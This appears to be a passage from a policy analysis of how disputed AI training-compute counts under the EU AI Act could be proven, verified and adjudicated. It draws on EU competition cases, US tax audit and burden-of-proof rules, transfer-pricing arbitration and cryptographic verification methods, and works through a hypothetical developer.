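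The right to be heard should prevent most such abuses. In United Parcel Service (C-265/17 P), the Commission had blocked UPS's purchase of its rival TNT, relying partly on an econometric model that it had changed without showing UPS the final version. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment of that decision in 2019. UPS had to show only that it might have defended itself better, not that the result would have been different. In Aalborg Portland (C-204/00 P), a 2004 cement cartel case, the Court explained that when the Commission relies on a document it never disclosed, the courts set that document aside and ask whether the remaining evidence proves the infringement.

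A court would therefore probably overturn a fine based on a secret compute count. The findings should state every input, the definition of utilisation and the treatment of recomputation. If the developer in the invented case saw only the total of 1.296 × 10^25 FLOP, it could not point out that about a quarter of it does not count. If some inputs are a cloud company's secrets, showing them only to the developer's outside experts is probably enough, as long as the developer can read the method and the result.

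The exclusion is more troubling when an internal document would help the developer. If two panel members wrote that recomputation explained most of the gap, the developer might never find out. A court can order the Commission to produce such a document, but a company usually has to give a concrete reason to think it matters.

The Commission can reduce the risk by having independent experts appointed under Article 92 do the analysis instead of the panel. Article 8(5) does not mention these experts, so their reports are easier to treat as evidence than a panel memo. In competition cases, the Commission's 2005 notice on access to the file makes the results of commissioned studies accessible, along with their terms of reference and methodology. The same practice would suit compute disputes, and the panel's deliberations could stay private.

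### The virtual data room in the Meta case

Rules on access to the file apply only to the documents in it. A dispute between Meta and the Commission produced a way to keep documents out of the file.

The Commission suspected Facebook (now Meta) of anticompetitive conduct in its use of data. *T-451/20* (2026), a set of lecture slides on the case, describes how the Commission first asked for internal documents by category in 2019 and received only a handful. It then demanded every document that contained certain search terms. After months of argument, it cut the number of people whose files it wanted from 58 to three. In its final decision, in May 2020, the Commission threatened a penalty of €8 million a day. Meta went to court, arguing that the search terms would also catch many irrelevant and private documents.

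In October 2020, the President of the General Court suspended the decision until there was a special procedure for documents unrelated to Meta's business that contained sensitive personal data. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-451/20* (2023) describes the procedure. Meta sent these documents on a separate electronic medium, and they went into a virtual data room. A limited number of investigators examined them there with Meta's lawyers present and selected those that would go on the file. There was a procedure for settling disagreements. Meta could remove people's names, but had to supply the full version if the Commission gave a reason for needing it.

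The General Court dismissed Meta's case in May 2023. A request is lawful if the Commission could reasonably suppose that the information may help it find out whether an infringement occurred. The judges reviewed only the search terms that Meta had challenged individually and presumed the rest valid. Meta's appeals appear to be pending. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (2026), Rantos also advises that the Commission need not use the data room when it requests documents that mix personal data with other information.

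The case gives a developer no right to a data room for its logs, because the room protected people's privacy, while a log contains mainly business secrets. Its more useful lesson is that a developer that objects to a whole cluster log will probably lose, whereas one that lists the unrelated jobs by number gives the court specific objections to review. The Commission could also offer a data room voluntarily, where its experts and the developer's lawyers would go through the cluster log together and put only the jobs linked to the disputed model on the file. A cloud company could do the same for a log that covers many customers. Whoever selects the jobs may leave out one that matters, so somebody should keep a sealed copy of the full log.

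### Technical ways of showing less

The hashes that reveal tampering can also limit what a company has to disclose. A cloud company can hash every reading, combine the hashes in a tree and deposit only the top hash with the Commission. It can later reveal a single reading and prove that it was in the original log by supplying some of the other hashes, and 32 are enough for the 2.6 billion readings in the invented case. The company has to attach a random number to each reading before hashing it. Otherwise, because each reading is a percentage, anyone could recover it by hashing every possible value.

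The Commission could then estimate utilisation from a random sample. If the readings have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a sample of a million, or about one reading in 2,600, would normally give the average to within 0.04 points. This is precise enough even for the invented case. Sampling cannot, however, correct a monitoring tool that measured the wrong thing. Hashes would also improve ordinary redaction under Article 9, because a developer that receives a redacted log could check that nobody had altered the visible rows instead of taking this on trust.

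**Examination on the developer's premises.** The Commission has no power to inspect, but a developer may prefer to show its raw logs on its own machines rather than send a copy. The visiting experts would leave with totals and notes. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a stricter version, in which the examiners take random samples from records whose hashes were recorded in advance and check them on computers cut off from all networks. Baker and colleagues say that small clusters that both sides can physically secure still need to be built.

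Leaving no copy protects secrets better than any terms of disclosure, but a court could not check the experts' work later unless the developer kept the log. The developer would also control the machine and could record what the experts searched for. In a model evaluation, the Commission can require the developer to turn off such recording.

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs an agreed program on data that even the machine's owner cannot read. It also signs a statement of which program ran. The cloud company could load its full log, the developer could load its job list and training settings, and the program would output only the totals. Neither company would see the other's data. The calculation is little more than addition, so it would need almost no computing power.

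Of the technical options, the enclave best suits the engineers who are not allowed to read the log. They could ask for a new total that excludes the hours in which chips stopped reporting, and the enclave would compute it without revealing any readings. The Commission would have to limit the number of requests, because enough totals would reveal the log. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, point out that everyone has to trust the chip's maker and the enclave's design. This need for trust is a smaller problem in an EU fining case than between rival states, but it is awkward if the accused developer also makes the chip.

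**Zero-knowledge proofs** remove the need to trust a chipmaker. They show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The prover writes the calculation as a huge set of equations, commits to all the values in it, and answers random challenges that it would almost certainly fail if the values were false. Checking the proof takes seconds at most in many systems, but producing it is slow because AI chips are built for 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, while the proofs use whole numbers of up to about 256 bits and must cover every intermediate result.

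| What the proof covers | Cost | What it would show about training compute |
|---|---|---|
| One pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens | About 13 minutes | Nothing about how the developer trained the model |
| One fine-tuning step that changes only a small add-on to a model of 3 to 13 billion parameters | Two to four minutes, about 1,000 times the step itself | That one declared step took place |
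| The score of a finished 13-billion-parameter model on text chosen by an auditor | 131 seconds for the main operations | Nothing about how the developer trained the model |
| Randomly chosen parts of a full training run | An estimated 2–10% added to the cost of training, not yet measured | That the declared run stayed below a stated total |

The first two rows come from Xia and colleagues. The third comes from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which leaves the training process out of the proof because including it would take too much computation to be practical. If proving the whole run in the invented case took 1,000 times as many chip-hours as the run itself, the proof would take 7.2 billion chip-hours, or about $14 billion at $2 per chip-hour.

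The cloud company could prove that its hidden log adds up to the stated total, and this would take far less computation than proving a training run. Xia and colleagues cite a time of 463 seconds for committing to and proving a table of about 270 million numbers on one server processor. At that rate, the company's 2.6 billion readings would take about 75 minutes, although a complete proof would need further steps. The developer would still be unable to challenge how the company took the readings, so the proof could not replace access by outside experts.

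The last row is a proposal from June 2026 by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. It would work as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the model's design, its data and its starting parameters, along with a maximum number of FLOP.
2. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results, while a device trusted by the auditor records hashes of the traffic between servers.
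3. The auditor picks steps at random. The developer repeats them and proves that randomly chosen results match the hashes. Checking 4,605 results would miss an error affecting 1% of them about once in 10^20 attempts.
4. Each proof adds the step's FLOP to a running total and confirms that the total is still below the maximum.

The auditor would learn the model's approximate size and number of layers, but not its design. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that proving a training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. Their method avoids most of that increase by checking samples. They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, or around mid-2029. Thirteen problems remain open, and the riskiest is proving the backward pass at a useful scale.

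A proposed method would let a developer prove that its total was below 10^25 FLOP without showing the Commission its logs, which no legal safeguard can offer. But the method does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that use only part of their network for each token. It also would not reveal a separate job that generated private synthetic data. The developer would have to set it up before training began, so it cannot help with runs that have already finished.

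## What tax audits do when records and returns disagree

When a training run has already finished, the Commission has to work with whatever records survive, as tax authorities do every year. A company declares its own income, holds most of the records behind the figure, and pays less tax if the figure is too low. Its banks and customers may report what they paid it, and the authority can check the declaration against those reports. Similarly, a developer declares its own training compute and holds most of the logs, while its cloud company has the bills. Erben and colleagues note that developers have a motive to under-report, because a low count avoids the duties attached to systemic risk.

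Taxpayers report income much more honestly when the payer also reports it. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority, estimated that in 2014 to 2016 taxpayers misreported about 1% of income when the payer reported the payment and withheld tax, and about 55% when the IRS received little or no outside information. Compute declarations resemble the second case. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that none of the three jurisdictions it examined had an independent technical way to check them.

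Several authors have compared compute with tax or accounting. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose that developers write itemised, auditable reports justifying each estimate and exemption, much as companies report to financial regulators. Unlike the Commission, they would count recomputation, which would put the model in the invented case over the threshold. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a tax on the tokens that models process for customers, with cloud companies checking developers' counts against their own logs. They concede that a tax on FLOP might be easier to audit. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) argue that AI taxes could use existing machinery for assessment and audit, which newer AI regulation often lacks. None of these works applies US rules on proof and appeals to a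 disputed compute declaration, so how those rules would work there can only be inferred.

### From audit to Tax Court

The IRS's *Examination of Returns, Appeal Rights, and Claims for Refund* (2013), a guide for taxpayers, explains that the IRS selects some returns by computer score and others because a third party's report does not match. Many audits end with no change or a refund. A dispute goes through these stages:

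1. **Examination.** The examiner tells the taxpayer which records to provide and explains any proposed changes. Most taxpayers accept them.
2. **Proposed adjustment.** A taxpayer who disagrees receives the examiner's report with a "30-day letter", and generally has 30 days to accept the changes or appeal.
3. **Appeal.** The Independent Office of Appeals, which is separate from the examiners, holds a conference. The taxpayer may bring witnesses.
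4. **Notice of deficiency.** If the two sides do not agree, the IRS formally states how much more tax it thinks the taxpayer owes. The taxpayer has 90 days to petition the Tax Court, or 150 days if the notice goes to an address abroad.
5. **Tax Court.** A court independent of the IRS decides the amount, normally before the taxpayer has to pay.

Unless the taxpayer consents, the IRS cannot impose the extra tax until the taxpayer has had a chance to petition the court, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent organisation within the IRS.

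In the EU procedure, an Article 91 request serves the same function as the examination, the preliminary findings resemble the examiner's report, and the Commission's decision resembles the notice of deficiency. The procedure has no equivalent of Appeals. The Tax Court reviews the facts anew and sets the figure itself, whereas EU judges can only annul a designation or leave it in place, and the developer must comply with the designation while the case is pending.

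### When a third party contradicts the return

American businesses send the IRS a form stating what they paid each contractor, which is the closest tax equivalent of a cloud company's log. In Portillo v. Commissioner (1991), a painting contractor had declared about $11,000 from one client, whose form showed about $35,000. A federal appeals court rejected the IRS's attempt to tax the difference because the IRS had relied on the form without investigating.

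Computers had made it easy to match third parties' forms with tax returns and demand tax on any mismatch. Mondaq's *Taxpayer Bill of Rights 2 Allows Challenge to Statutory Notice* explains that Congress added section 6201(d) to the tax code to curb abuses of this kind. The rule, as published in Tax Notes, protects a taxpayer who raises a reasonable dispute about a third party's report and has fully cooperated with the IRS, including by giving it access to documents and witnesses. In court, the IRS must then produce "reasonable and probative information" in addition to the report. The IRS's lawyers accept in a memo that the agency may have to go back to the company that filed the form.

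Suppose a cloud company's log shows 50% hardware utilisation, and the developer disputes it and opens its own records. Under a similar rule, the Commission could not rely on the log alone and would need further evidence, such as the settings of the monitoring software. The rule would encourage the developer to cooperate and the Commission to investigate before it decides.

The Commission would find this harder than the IRS does because it cannot compel a cloud company to answer. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud companies for data to prove compliance. If "full cooperation" included making that request, developers would have a reason to use the scheme.

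### When the taxpayer has no records

Section 6001 of the US tax code requires everyone liable for a tax to keep the records that the IRS prescribes. Taxpayers without records are at a disadvantage because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Welch v. Helvering* (1933). Thomas Welch had repaid the debts of a bankrupt grain company he used to work for, to restore his standing with its customers, and deducted the payments from his income. The court presumed that the IRS's finding against him was correct and held that he had to prove it wrong, which he had not done. *A Reply to Professor Schoenfeld* (2001), a law review article, gives a common justification for such rules, which is that whoever has the information should have to produce it.

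The presumption that an assessment is correct has limits. In *Helvering v. Taylor* (1935), the IRS had demanded another $9,156.69 in tax after a sale of shares. The taxpayer proved that this was too much, but the evidence did not show the right amount. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he did not have to prove the right amount, and the case went back for a new calculation. In a later case, an appeals court refused to apply the presumption because the IRS had disallowed all of a taxpayer's costs, even though its own figures proved that he had some.

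If the Commission's compute count had the same presumption, the developer in the invented case would have good reason to keep a record of its training settings, since they could reduce the log's total by 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. But the Commission could lose the presumption by ignoring its own evidence. If its job records showed that each step took four seconds, as it would with full recomputation, the Commission could not simply count the whole 1.296 × 10^25 FLOP.

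Congress softened the rule in 1998 through section 7491 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Burden of proof*, which requires the IRS to prove a disputed fact if the taxpayer has introduced credible evidence, kept the required records and cooperated with reasonable requests. Credible evidence requires more than apparent sincerity. In a 2007 case described in the Journal of Accountancy, the Tax Court found a man's testimony about $276,362 of business expenses "sincere" but rejected his claim because he had produced no books or records. Taxpayers who never made the required records still bear the burden of proof and "can expect to lose", according to Mondaq's *Burden of Proof Shifted to IRS on Some Issues*.

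A company can use section 7491 only if its net worth is at most $7 million and it has no more than 500 employees. The training run in the invented case would cost about twice that limit, so hardly any developer near the compute threshold would qualify.

An EU version should drop the size limit and keep the conditions. The Commission would have to prove that a model crossed the threshold if its developer had kept its logs and answered every request, but a developer that had deleted its logs would have to prove that the model stayed below it. For designations, this would be close to what the General Court decided in Zalando. The rule would be fair only if the law first specified which logs developers must keep and for how long, and the AI Act has no such requirement for raw hardware logs.

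### Reconstructing the total

When a taxpayer's records are missing or unreliable, the IRS can work out income indirectly. It may add up all the deposits in the taxpayer's bank accounts and subtract those that were not income, such as loans. Or it may use changes in wealth:

income = increase in net worth + spending − non-taxable receipts

In *Morris Wexler and Annabel Wexler v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1957), the owner of a large racing stable no longer had records because they no longer existed. The court held that the IRS could use a method it believed clearly reflected his income, and that he had to prove the result wrong.

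The equivalent for compute is the hardware formula with an assumed utilisation, minus any work the developer proves should not count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that recomputation may cause chips to perform 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a run declared at 10^25, which is half as much again. Full recomputation adds only a third in the invented case, so a standard percentage deduction would be a poor substitute for evidence about the particular run.

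Suppose that the developer in the invented case owns 20,000 chips and has lost its logs, so nobody can measure how many of them trained the model or how hard they worked. The Commission could choose among several defaults for the 50 days, before subtracting anything the developer can prove:

| Default | FLOP |
|---|---|
| All 20,000 chips at peak speed | 8.64 × 10^25 |
| All 20,000 chips at 60% utilisation | 5.18 × 10^25 |
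| 6,000 chips at 60% utilisation | 1.56 × 10^25 |
| 6,000 chips at 40% utilisation | 1.04 × 10^25 |

Assuming the developer used its full cluster capacity for training would give it the strongest reason to keep logs, but no cluster runs at peak speed for 50 days. Even a 60% default would count any work for customers as training. Under the rule in Taylor, the developer could overturn either figure by proving with customers' bills that it was too high, without proving the correct figure.

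When the log is missing, 60% utilization, the top of the typical range, is a better default than 40%, the middle, because few developers could then gain from losing their records. At 40%, the developer's count for 6,000 chips would be a fifth lower than the 1.296 × 10^25 operations in the missing log. The Commission would still need some evidence, such as a project budget or a network plan, that about 6,000 chips worked on the model.

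Irwin and colleagues propose something similar for their token tax. If an auditor cannot verify a developer's count, the developer pays a "norm" rate based on average use for that type of model. They add that nobody has yet worked out how to set such rates. Under US law, the IRS bears the burden of proof in court if it reconstructs an individual's income solely from statistics about unrelated taxpayers. A default based only on other developers' utilisation would deserve similar suspicion, and would be harder to defend than one that starts from the developer's own chips and dates.

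### Estimates that count against poor record-keepers

George M. Cohan, a Broadway producer and performer, spent heavily on travel and entertainment in the 1920s but kept no proper accounts. The tax tribunal allowed him no deduction for expenses he couldn't itemise. In 1930 an appeals court held that the tribunal should have estimated the expenses, "bearing heavily if it chooses" on a taxpayer who had caused the uncertainty.

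The Tax Court used the Cohan rule in *Nichols Loan Corp. of Terre Haute v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, where companies had shared overheads between a loan business and an insurance business without keeping cost records. The court allocated overheads equal to half of the insurance business's gross commissions to that business, and one of the appeal judges called the formula reasonable. A developer that trains models and serves customers on the same cluster has a similar problem dividing its compute between the two uses.

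Courts do not always estimate expenses for taxpayers with poor records. In *Crepeau v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, a taxpayer argued that the court had to approximate his expenses from his own testimony, but the judges said Cohan did not require this. According to The Tax Adviser, Cohan himself would lose today because Congress later required proper records for travel and entertainment.

Suppose the developer in the invented case proves that it used recomputation but not how much. A judge following Cohan might allow half of the possible 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which would leave a count of 1.146 × 10^25. To get down to the threshold, the developer would need a deduction of 2.96 × 10^24, or almost 99% of the maximum. Half a deduction would therefore not help the developer, though it could save a taxpayer a good deal of money. The rule would encourage developers to keep records of their training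 settings, but it would also punish a small gap in the records as severely as a large one.

### Documents kept abroad

Section 982 of the Internal Revenue Code deals with taxpayers who withhold foreign documents during an audit and then produce them in court. If an ordinary request fails, the IRS can send a formal one by registered or certified mail. If the taxpayer does not substantially comply within 90 days and the IRS asks the court to exclude the documents, the taxpayer may not use any foreign document covered by the request in a later civil case. The taxpayer can plead reasonable cause, but a foreign law that punishes disclosure does not count. The IRS's *Issuing a Formal Document Request* tells examiners that they may ask for anything that "may be relevant", a phrase US courts interpret broadly.

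The penalty affects only taxpayers who want to use some of the documents, because someone whose foreign records are all damaging loses nothing by withholding them. But a broad request makes it risky to hand over only the helpful records. If the Commission had this power and asked for the training settings and job records of every site, a developer that wanted to prove recomputation would have to hand over the records of its second data centre too.

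About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, so the rule would cover most developers' logs. There would be little reason to limit it to foreign records, because the Commission cannot search a data centre in the EU either. The rule would need new legislation, since under Knauf Gips a company may contest facts in court even if it did not contest them before the Commission. Even with that legislation, excluding evidence that might clear a developer would be much harder to justify in a case about a fine than in one about a designation.

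### Where the comparison fails

A tax assessment recovers money the taxpayer already owed, whereas a fine under the AI Act is a punishment, to which the presumption of innocence applies. In US law, the taxpayer usually has to disprove an assessment, but the IRS has to prove fraud. In a dispute over tax for the late 1920s, the Board of Tax Appeals, the Tax Court's predecessor, upheld the tax because the taxpayer had not overcome the presumption in the IRS's favour, but rejected a 50% fraud penalty because the IRS had not proved fraud. The Commission could similarly use default figures and presumptions for designations, but it should not base fines on them.

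Tax also varies continuously with income. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, a $1 million error in taxable income changes the bill by $210,000, and smaller errors change it proportionally less. With a compute threshold, as in the invented case, an error of half a percent can determine whether the count exceeds it, while raising a count from 2 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP adds no duties. Tax law has some thresholds, such as the number of days that make a foreigner a US resident, but most audits are about amounts.

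The difference between a tax debt and a compute threshold matters most in settlements. If the IRS has a 60% chance of winning $10 million, it and the taxpayer can settle for about $6 million. A regulator and an AI developer can't split the question of whether a model exceeds a compute threshold in the same way, because the answer is either yes or no. They could still agree on separate inputs, such as the number of chips, or on a smaller fine.

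The IRS can also compare a return with millions of others and with the same company's earlier returns. The AI Office has at most tens of models near the threshold to compare, and developers keep changing their chips and training methods. An unusual tax return is therefore much better evidence of a mistake than an unusual compute declaration.

### Adding an appeals office to the EU procedure

The IRS set up its appeals function in 1927, and Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2019, according to Parker Tax Publishing (2022). Appeals are open to taxpayers generally, and the IRS describes the process as less formal and less costly than court, without complex rules of evidence. Appeals officers may settle a case based on each side's chances in court, and US law restricts their private conversations with IRS examiners.

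The Commission could probably create a similar appeals officer without amending the AI Act. It created the hearing officer for competition cases by its own decision, and it could add the appeals officer to the Procedural Regulation. The officer would report to someone outside the AI Office, hear the engineers from both sides together, and recommend a compute count or a settlement. The Commission would still adopt the final decision, so the officer would be less independent than a court.

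The best time for an appeal would be after the developer's written reply to the preliminary findings, when both sides have stated their case and the Commission has not yet committed itself in public. If the developer had 30 days to appeal, the officer had another 30 to hold a meeting, and a recommendation followed within 30 more, the extra stage would take three months. Zalando waited 28 months for the General Court's judgment. If court cases over compute took as long, the stage would have to keep more than about one in nine of them out of court to save time overall. It would succeed most often in disputes about arithmetic.

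Developers might use the appeal stage to stall, or save their best evidence for it. A fixed deadline would limit stalling. To prevent developers from holding back evidence, the officer could send new evidence back to the investigators for comment, as IRS Appeals does, though this might add a few weeks.

Finding suitable people would be harder. The AI Office already has too few engineers who can read cluster logs, and an appeals officer could not use those who had worked on the case. One lawyer with experience as a hearing officer, assisted by scientific panel members who had taken no part in the investigation, would probably be enough for the few disputes likely in the first years.

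An appeal should postpone a fine but not a model's designation as a systemic risk. The IRS can wait because interest accrues on unpaid tax, so the government eventually recovers most of the cost of the delay. But if a model does pose a systemic risk, nobody can later make up for three months without the required evaluations and security measures. A developer that wins its appeal will have spent money on precautions that were not required, but that is usually the smaller loss.

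## What transfer-pricing disputes teach about contested estimates

Transfer-pricing disputes are harder to settle than ordinary tax disputes, which usually concern money that somebody received or spent and can often be settled with a bank statement. A transfer price is what one company in a group charges another for goods, services or the use of a patent, and it affects how much of the group's profit is taxed in each country. Suppose a US company licenses a patent to its Irish subsidiary, which earns $100 million before paying for the licence. With a royalty of $30 million, the group pays US tax on $30 million and Irish tax on $70 million. With a royalty of $60 million, most of the profit moves to the United States. The group could pick either price because it controls both companies.

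Most countries therefore require an "arm's length" price, the one that independent companies would have agreed on. This price has to be estimated, because no independent companies made the deal. One economist may base the estimate on a similar licence between unrelated companies, while another may work out what an independent manufacturer would earn for the subsidiary's work and treat the rest of the profit as royalty. Both methods are defensible, but they can give very different answers.

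Disputes over training compute resemble transfer-pricing disputes more than cases of hidden income. Honest engineers can reach different totals for the same run, and the European Commission lets providers choose their method. Two authorities may also count differently. One that counted recomputation would put the model in the invented case over 10^25 FLOP, while the Commission, which excludes it, might not. But chips perform a definite number of operations, so good records can settle much of a compute dispute, whereas in transfer pricing no record can show a price that nobody negotiated.

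### Medtronic's royalty

Medtronic, an American medical device maker, licensed its technology to an affiliate in Puerto Rico. The IRS thought the affiliate had paid far too little for the technology in 2005 and 2006, and demanded nearly $1.4 billion in extra tax. Medtronic based its price on a licence it had once granted to an outside company, while the IRS compared the affiliate's profits with those of other manufacturers.

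The Tax Court first ruled in 2016, largely for Medtronic. According to KPMG's *Eighth Circuit* (2025), the court found that the company owed $26.7 million for 2005 and had overpaid $12.4 million for 2006. The net amount was about a hundredth of what the IRS had sought. An appeals court sent the case back in 2018 because the Tax Court had not made enough findings to show that the outside licence was a fair comparison. The Tax Court then rejected both sides' methods and devised its own.

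In September 2025, the Eighth Circuit rejected the Tax Court's method too. It agreed that Medtronic's method was not the best one and sent the case back again (Miller & Chevalier, *Eighth Circuit Remands Medtronic Transfer Pricing Case (Again)*, 2025). By then, two decades had passed since the tax years in question (Harshberger, *Medtronic Ruling Slams Tax Court Method*, 2025). Medtronic asked the court to reconsider the following month (Moses, *Medtronic Says 8th Circ. Wrongly Tossed Tax Court's Method*, 2025).

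The judges had full access to the evidence and still could not set a figure that survived appeal, mainly because nobody had settled the method beforehand. A tax debt keeps its value over 20 years if interest accrues, but a ruling on a model's training compute would be nearly worthless after five. Tax authorities have developed four ways to avoid or shorten such cases, and some would work much better for compute than others.

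### Records written at the time

The simplest lesson is to reward companies for explaining their figures before anyone disputes them. Under section 6662 of the US tax code, a company whose transfer prices prove badly wrong can owe a penalty of 20% or 40% of the underpaid tax. It must still pay the tax, but it avoids the penalty if it chose and applied its method reasonably, had the supporting documents ready when it filed its return, and hands them over within 30 days of a request. The documents must also explain which other methods it considered and why it rejected them.

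The same division would suit the AI Act. A developer that recorded its counting method and inputs during training, and kept them up to date, would be safe from a fine if the total later proved slightly too low, though the Commission could still designate the model. In the invented case, the developer would have had to explain why it used the simple formula, which leaves out attention, when a detailed one might have added 6%. That explanation would be useful because the count of 9.0 × 10^24 was close to the Act's threshold of 10^25.

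Companies can commission a study to justify the price they want, so the US rule requires a reasonable method as well as detailed documentation. A compute rule would need the same requirement, along with proof of the documentation's date. The developer could provide that proof by sending the AI Office a hash of the file.

### Negotiation between two states

If the IRS raised the Irish subsidiary's royalty from $30 million to $60 million and Ireland did not lower the subsidiary's taxable profit to match, the group would pay tax twice on the same $30 million. Tax treaties let the company ask the two authorities to negotiate, which tax officials call the mutual agreement procedure. The company supplies information, but the authorities make the deal. OECD's *Manual on Effective Mutual Agreement Procedures* (2026) gives them 59 best practices, none of them binding. (The OECD is an organisation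 of mostly wealthy countries that sets many international tax standards.)

Most of these negotiations succeed, but slowly. The OECD's *Tax certainty* (2025) covers practically all cases worldwide in 2024. Transfer-pricing cases took an average of 30.9 months, compared with 24.5 months for other cases. Of all cases closed that year, 76% were fully resolved and 4% ended without agreement.

New transfer-pricing cases rose by 29% in 2024, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Sees Boom in New Tax Dispute Resolution Cases Worldwide* (2025). BDO's *Transfer Pricing News* gives a total of 1,265 new cases, while Pinner (2025), in *OECD Reports Sharp Uptick In Transfer Pricing Dispute Cases*, gives more than 2,500. Twice 1,265 is 2,530, so the two totals probably differ because of a counting rule, with one including each case once and the other including it once for each country.

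The procedure would work poorly for compute disputes. Within the EU, the Commission decides alone, so it has no second authority to negotiate with. A foreign regulator might reach a different total, but this would not harm a developer the way double taxation harms a company, because each regulator can apply its own total under its own law. The procedure's high success rate also depends on money being divisible, which lets two tax authorities compromise on an amount without either conceding that its method was wrong.

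### The EU's tax arbitration

For cases that negotiation does not settle, the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive (EU) 2017/1852* (2017) gives companies a route to arbitration between member states. It sets a deadline for every stage:

1. The tax authorities have six months to accept or reject the company's complaint.
2. They then have two years to agree, which they can extend by one year.
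3. If they fail, the company has 50 days to ask for an advisory commission, and the authorities have 120 days to set it up.
4. The advisory commission has six months to give its opinion, or nine in difficult cases.
5. The authorities have six more months to settle the case. They may agree on a different solution, but if they cannot agree, the opinion binds them.

Without extensions, this adds up to just under four years. In a dispute between two states, the advisory commission normally has five members: an official from each state, an independent person chosen by each state, and a chair, who is a judge unless the others decide otherwise. If the authorities have not agreed on rules for choosing the independent members, they draw lots.

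The last stage offers a sensible compromise for compute disputes. An expert body's count could bind the Commission and the developer unless both agreed to depart from it. They could then correct an obvious mistake without going to court. Like any binding expert finding, this would need new EU legislation.

The rules on independence are also stricter than those for experts under the AI Act. A state can object to anyone who has worked for or advised the company in the past five years. For 12 months after the decision, the independent members may not take a job with the company or any other position that would have justified an objection. The Commission's experts on AI models face no such rule. But the directive caps the independent members' fees at €1,000 a day, which would attract few engineers who can read a cluster's logs.

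Tax authorities may withhold information about trade secrets from the advisory commission, but in a compute dispute that exception would cover most of the evidence. A state may also deny access to arbitration if it has penalised the company for fraud, wilful default or gross negligence over the same income. A compute scheme should have a similar exclusion, because a panel chosen to settle honest disagreements is poorly placed to investigate falsified logs.

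### Final offers and a fixed threshold

The advisory commission forms its own opinion and can choose any figure. The directive also lets the states agree on final-offer arbitration, in which each side submits a figure and the arbitrator must adopt one of the two. The OECD's multilateral tax treaty of 2016 makes final-offer arbitration the default for countries that accept its arbitration rules.

Final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must accept one side's offer unchanged, discourages exaggeration. An arbitrator who can choose any figure may split the difference, which gives each side a reason to start from an extreme position. Under the final-offer rule, an extreme offer will probably lose. The arbitrator also needs less time, because the only decision is which offer is closer to the truth.

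Suppose the two sides in the invented case submit the figures they already have. The developer offers 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and the Commission offers the log's total, 1.296 × 10^25. The midpoint is 1.098 × 10^25, so an arbitrator whose own estimate is below that must adopt the developer's figure.

| Arbitrator's own estimate (FLOP) | Offer the arbitrator must adopt | Official result | Correct side of 10^25? |
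|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 | Below | Yes |
| 1.05 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^24 | Below | No |
| 1.15 × 10^25 | 1.296 × 10^25 | Above | Yes |

The case in the second row could easily arise. If the remainder counts and the developer used recomputation for only part of the model, adding 2.46 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 3.0 × 10^24, the right count is 1.05 × 10^25. The arbitrator must then rule that the model is under the threshold despite knowing that it is over. Every estimate between 10^25 and 1.098 × 10^25 leads to the same mistake, and that range covers a quarter of the distance between the offers.

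In a tax case, adopting a figure of 90 when the true figure is 105 costs one treasury the tax on 15, and over many cases such errors may roughly cancel out. But an error about whether training compute crossed a threshold either releases the developer from all the extra duties or imposes all of them.

The Commission could respond by lowering its offer to 1.02 × 10^25. The midpoint would then fall to 9.6 × 10^24, and the Commission would win if the arbitrator's estimate were 1.05 × 10^25. But it would also win if the estimate were 9.8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, as the developer claims. If both sides cared only about the threshold, the developer would offer 9.99 × 10^24 and the Commission 1.001 × 10^25. The midpoint would then be exactly 10^25 and the arbitrator would always choose the correct side, but neither offer would be anyone's real estimate. It would be simpler to ask the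 arbitrator whether the model is above the threshold.

Some tax cases depend on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a person is resident in a country, that must be answered before any amount can be decided. The 2016 treaty lets authorities submit alternative offers for each possible answer, so the arbitrators can settle that question first. In a compute dispute, settling the yes-or-no question leaves hardly anything to arbitrate.

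An independent opinion is therefore the better model. The arbitrator can report 1.05 × 10^25, list the inputs and identify which decided the result. But the arbitrator may compromise out of habit. Splitting the difference in the invented case gives 1.098 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, so the Commission would win regardless of the evidence on recomputation. Requiring a reasoned finding on each input would make such a compromise harder to hide.

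### Agreeing on the method first

In an advance pricing agreement, a company and a tax authority settle the method before the transactions take place. Thomson Reuters' *IRS 2025 Advance Pricing Agreement Report Released* (2026) describes the US version as voluntary and limited to specified transactions. Each year the company applies the agreed method to what actually happened and reports the result, so the agreement does not fix its profit in advance. The agreement also lists "critical assumptions", facts about the business that must stay true for the method to remain valid. If one fails, the two sides revise the agreement or cancel it.

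By the end of 2025, the IRS had completed 2,676 advance pricing agreements since 1991 and revoked or cancelled only 11, according to *Internal Revenue Bulletin No. 2026–16* (2026). The low number of revocations and cancellations might mean that the agreements work well, or that the IRS seldom finds out when a company departs from one. Companies evidently like them, since half of the 110 agreements completed in 2025 were renewals.

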